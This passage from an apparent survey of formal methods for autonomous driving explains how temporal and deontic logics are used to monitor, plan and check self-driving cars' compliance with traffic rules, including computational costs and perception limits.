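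For this reason, many systems check a planned trajectory before the car follows it. According to the survey by Manas and colleagues, these systems reject a plan that violates a rule, or a safety supervisor intervenes. The car then needs a safe alternative. In the van scene, it can still stop behind the van if the monitor rejects GO within the first 2.7 s. The monitoring program itself can contain errors, so one group formally proved its rule checkers correct.

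Monitors can also record why a car broke a rule. The survey describes a system with a basic ban on crossing solid lines and an exception for going round a stalled vehicle "with caution". If the car crosses the line, the monitor can check whether the exception applied and save the result for investigators, but an engineer must first define "with caution".

Constrained planning applies the rules during the search for a trajectory. Some rules are easy to include. Keeping at least 35 m behind a lorry, for example, is a simple inequality. Rules with "eventually" or "or" are harder because they give the planner discrete choices. If a planner works in steps of 0.1 s, a car that must be back in its lane within five seconds can satisfy this rule at any of 51 time steps. Each further rule of this kind multiplies the number of combinations, and the planner has only a fraction of a second to find a trajectory.

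Removing illegal manoeuvres before the detailed search begins reduces computation. The survey describes a planner that looks up the regulations for its current surroundings and disables overtaking in a no-passing zone. In the van scene, this would exclude WAIT as well as GO unless the database included the exception for stationary vehicles. Alternatively, a planner can penalise rule violations instead of forbidding them. It can then still find a trajectory when no legal one exists, but if the penalty is too low, it will break the rule to save time.

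### Expressive power and speed

A logic that can express more usually takes longer to check.

| Question | Language | What a program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car break the rule on this drive? | MTL or Signal Temporal Logic | Evaluate one trajectory |
| Can the car break the rule in any situation in the model? | LTL or CTL* | Search the whole model |
| Ought the car to avoid something? | DAU | Search the model and compare the values of the car's actions |
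| Does one norm follow from others in every possible model? | Full first-order logic | No algorithm can answer this in every case |

The DAU checker's logical test takes time that grows in proportion to the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula. For a conditional obligation, the time also grows exponentially with the number of steps the condition covers. Traffic rules are mostly short, so the size of the model is often the bigger problem. Suppose an engineer divides the road in the van scene into 150 positions and allows 15 speeds and two lanes. The car then has 4,500 possible states. Adding an oncoming car with as many states brings the model to about 20 million states, and adding a pedestrian with 100 possible positions brings it to about 2 billion.

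One solution is to use a less expressive fragment of a logic. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a fragment of LTL in which a finite stretch of driving can establish that a formula is true. It can express that if a pedestrian is on the road now, the car slows down until she reaches the sidewalk, but not that the car always slows down for pedestrians, because no finite drive can confirm that.

Engineers can also use different logics at different stages. They could use DAU during development to work out that the car ought to let the oncoming driver pass, and then give the monitor only the temporal formula ¬*out* U *gone*. The monitor would be fast, but it could not derive obligations in situations the engineers had not considered.

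### Learned driving systems and perception

An engineer can evaluate a logical formula on a car's trajectory, because the car has a position and a speed whatever software controls it. This works even for driving systems that use a neural network to turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands, though such a network need not contain any symbol for "solid line" or "gives way". Manas and colleagues checked translated rules on trajectories that complied with them and on others that did not. To do this, they had to write functions that computed the predicates from the trajectory data.

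Prakken likewise argues that traffic law mainly governs how a car behaves, so a system that cannot explain its decisions may be less of a problem here than in other legal applications. If a case goes to court, a log of the system's internal actions may be enough. But even if a car learns to drive by training, its developers need a formal specification of the law to test it against.

This reply is convincing for monitoring, and for checking plans if the network produces a path before the car follows it. It does not work for formulas about obligation, because showing that the car ought to have chosen WAIT also requires a model of the car's alternatives and their values, which somebody has to build separately from the network.

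Rule-based systems, learned systems and the monitors that check them all depend on perception. TR2MTL assumes that sensors detect objects correctly and that a detailed map describes the road. If a car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, its monitor may report full compliance while the car drives through the junction without stopping. Prakken cites a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels, so it could not recognise a police officer waving for traffic to stop. The car might have avoided hitting the officer but still disobeyed the order.

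Some logics can represent this uncertainty. In Chance Constrained Temporal Logic, which Mehdipour and colleagues review, a formula can require a condition to be true with at least a given probability. For example, a formula could allow the car to cross the solid line only if there is at least a 99% probability that the other lane is clear. But that probability comes from the car's perception system, and if the system overestimates it, the formula can be true when the lane is not safe.
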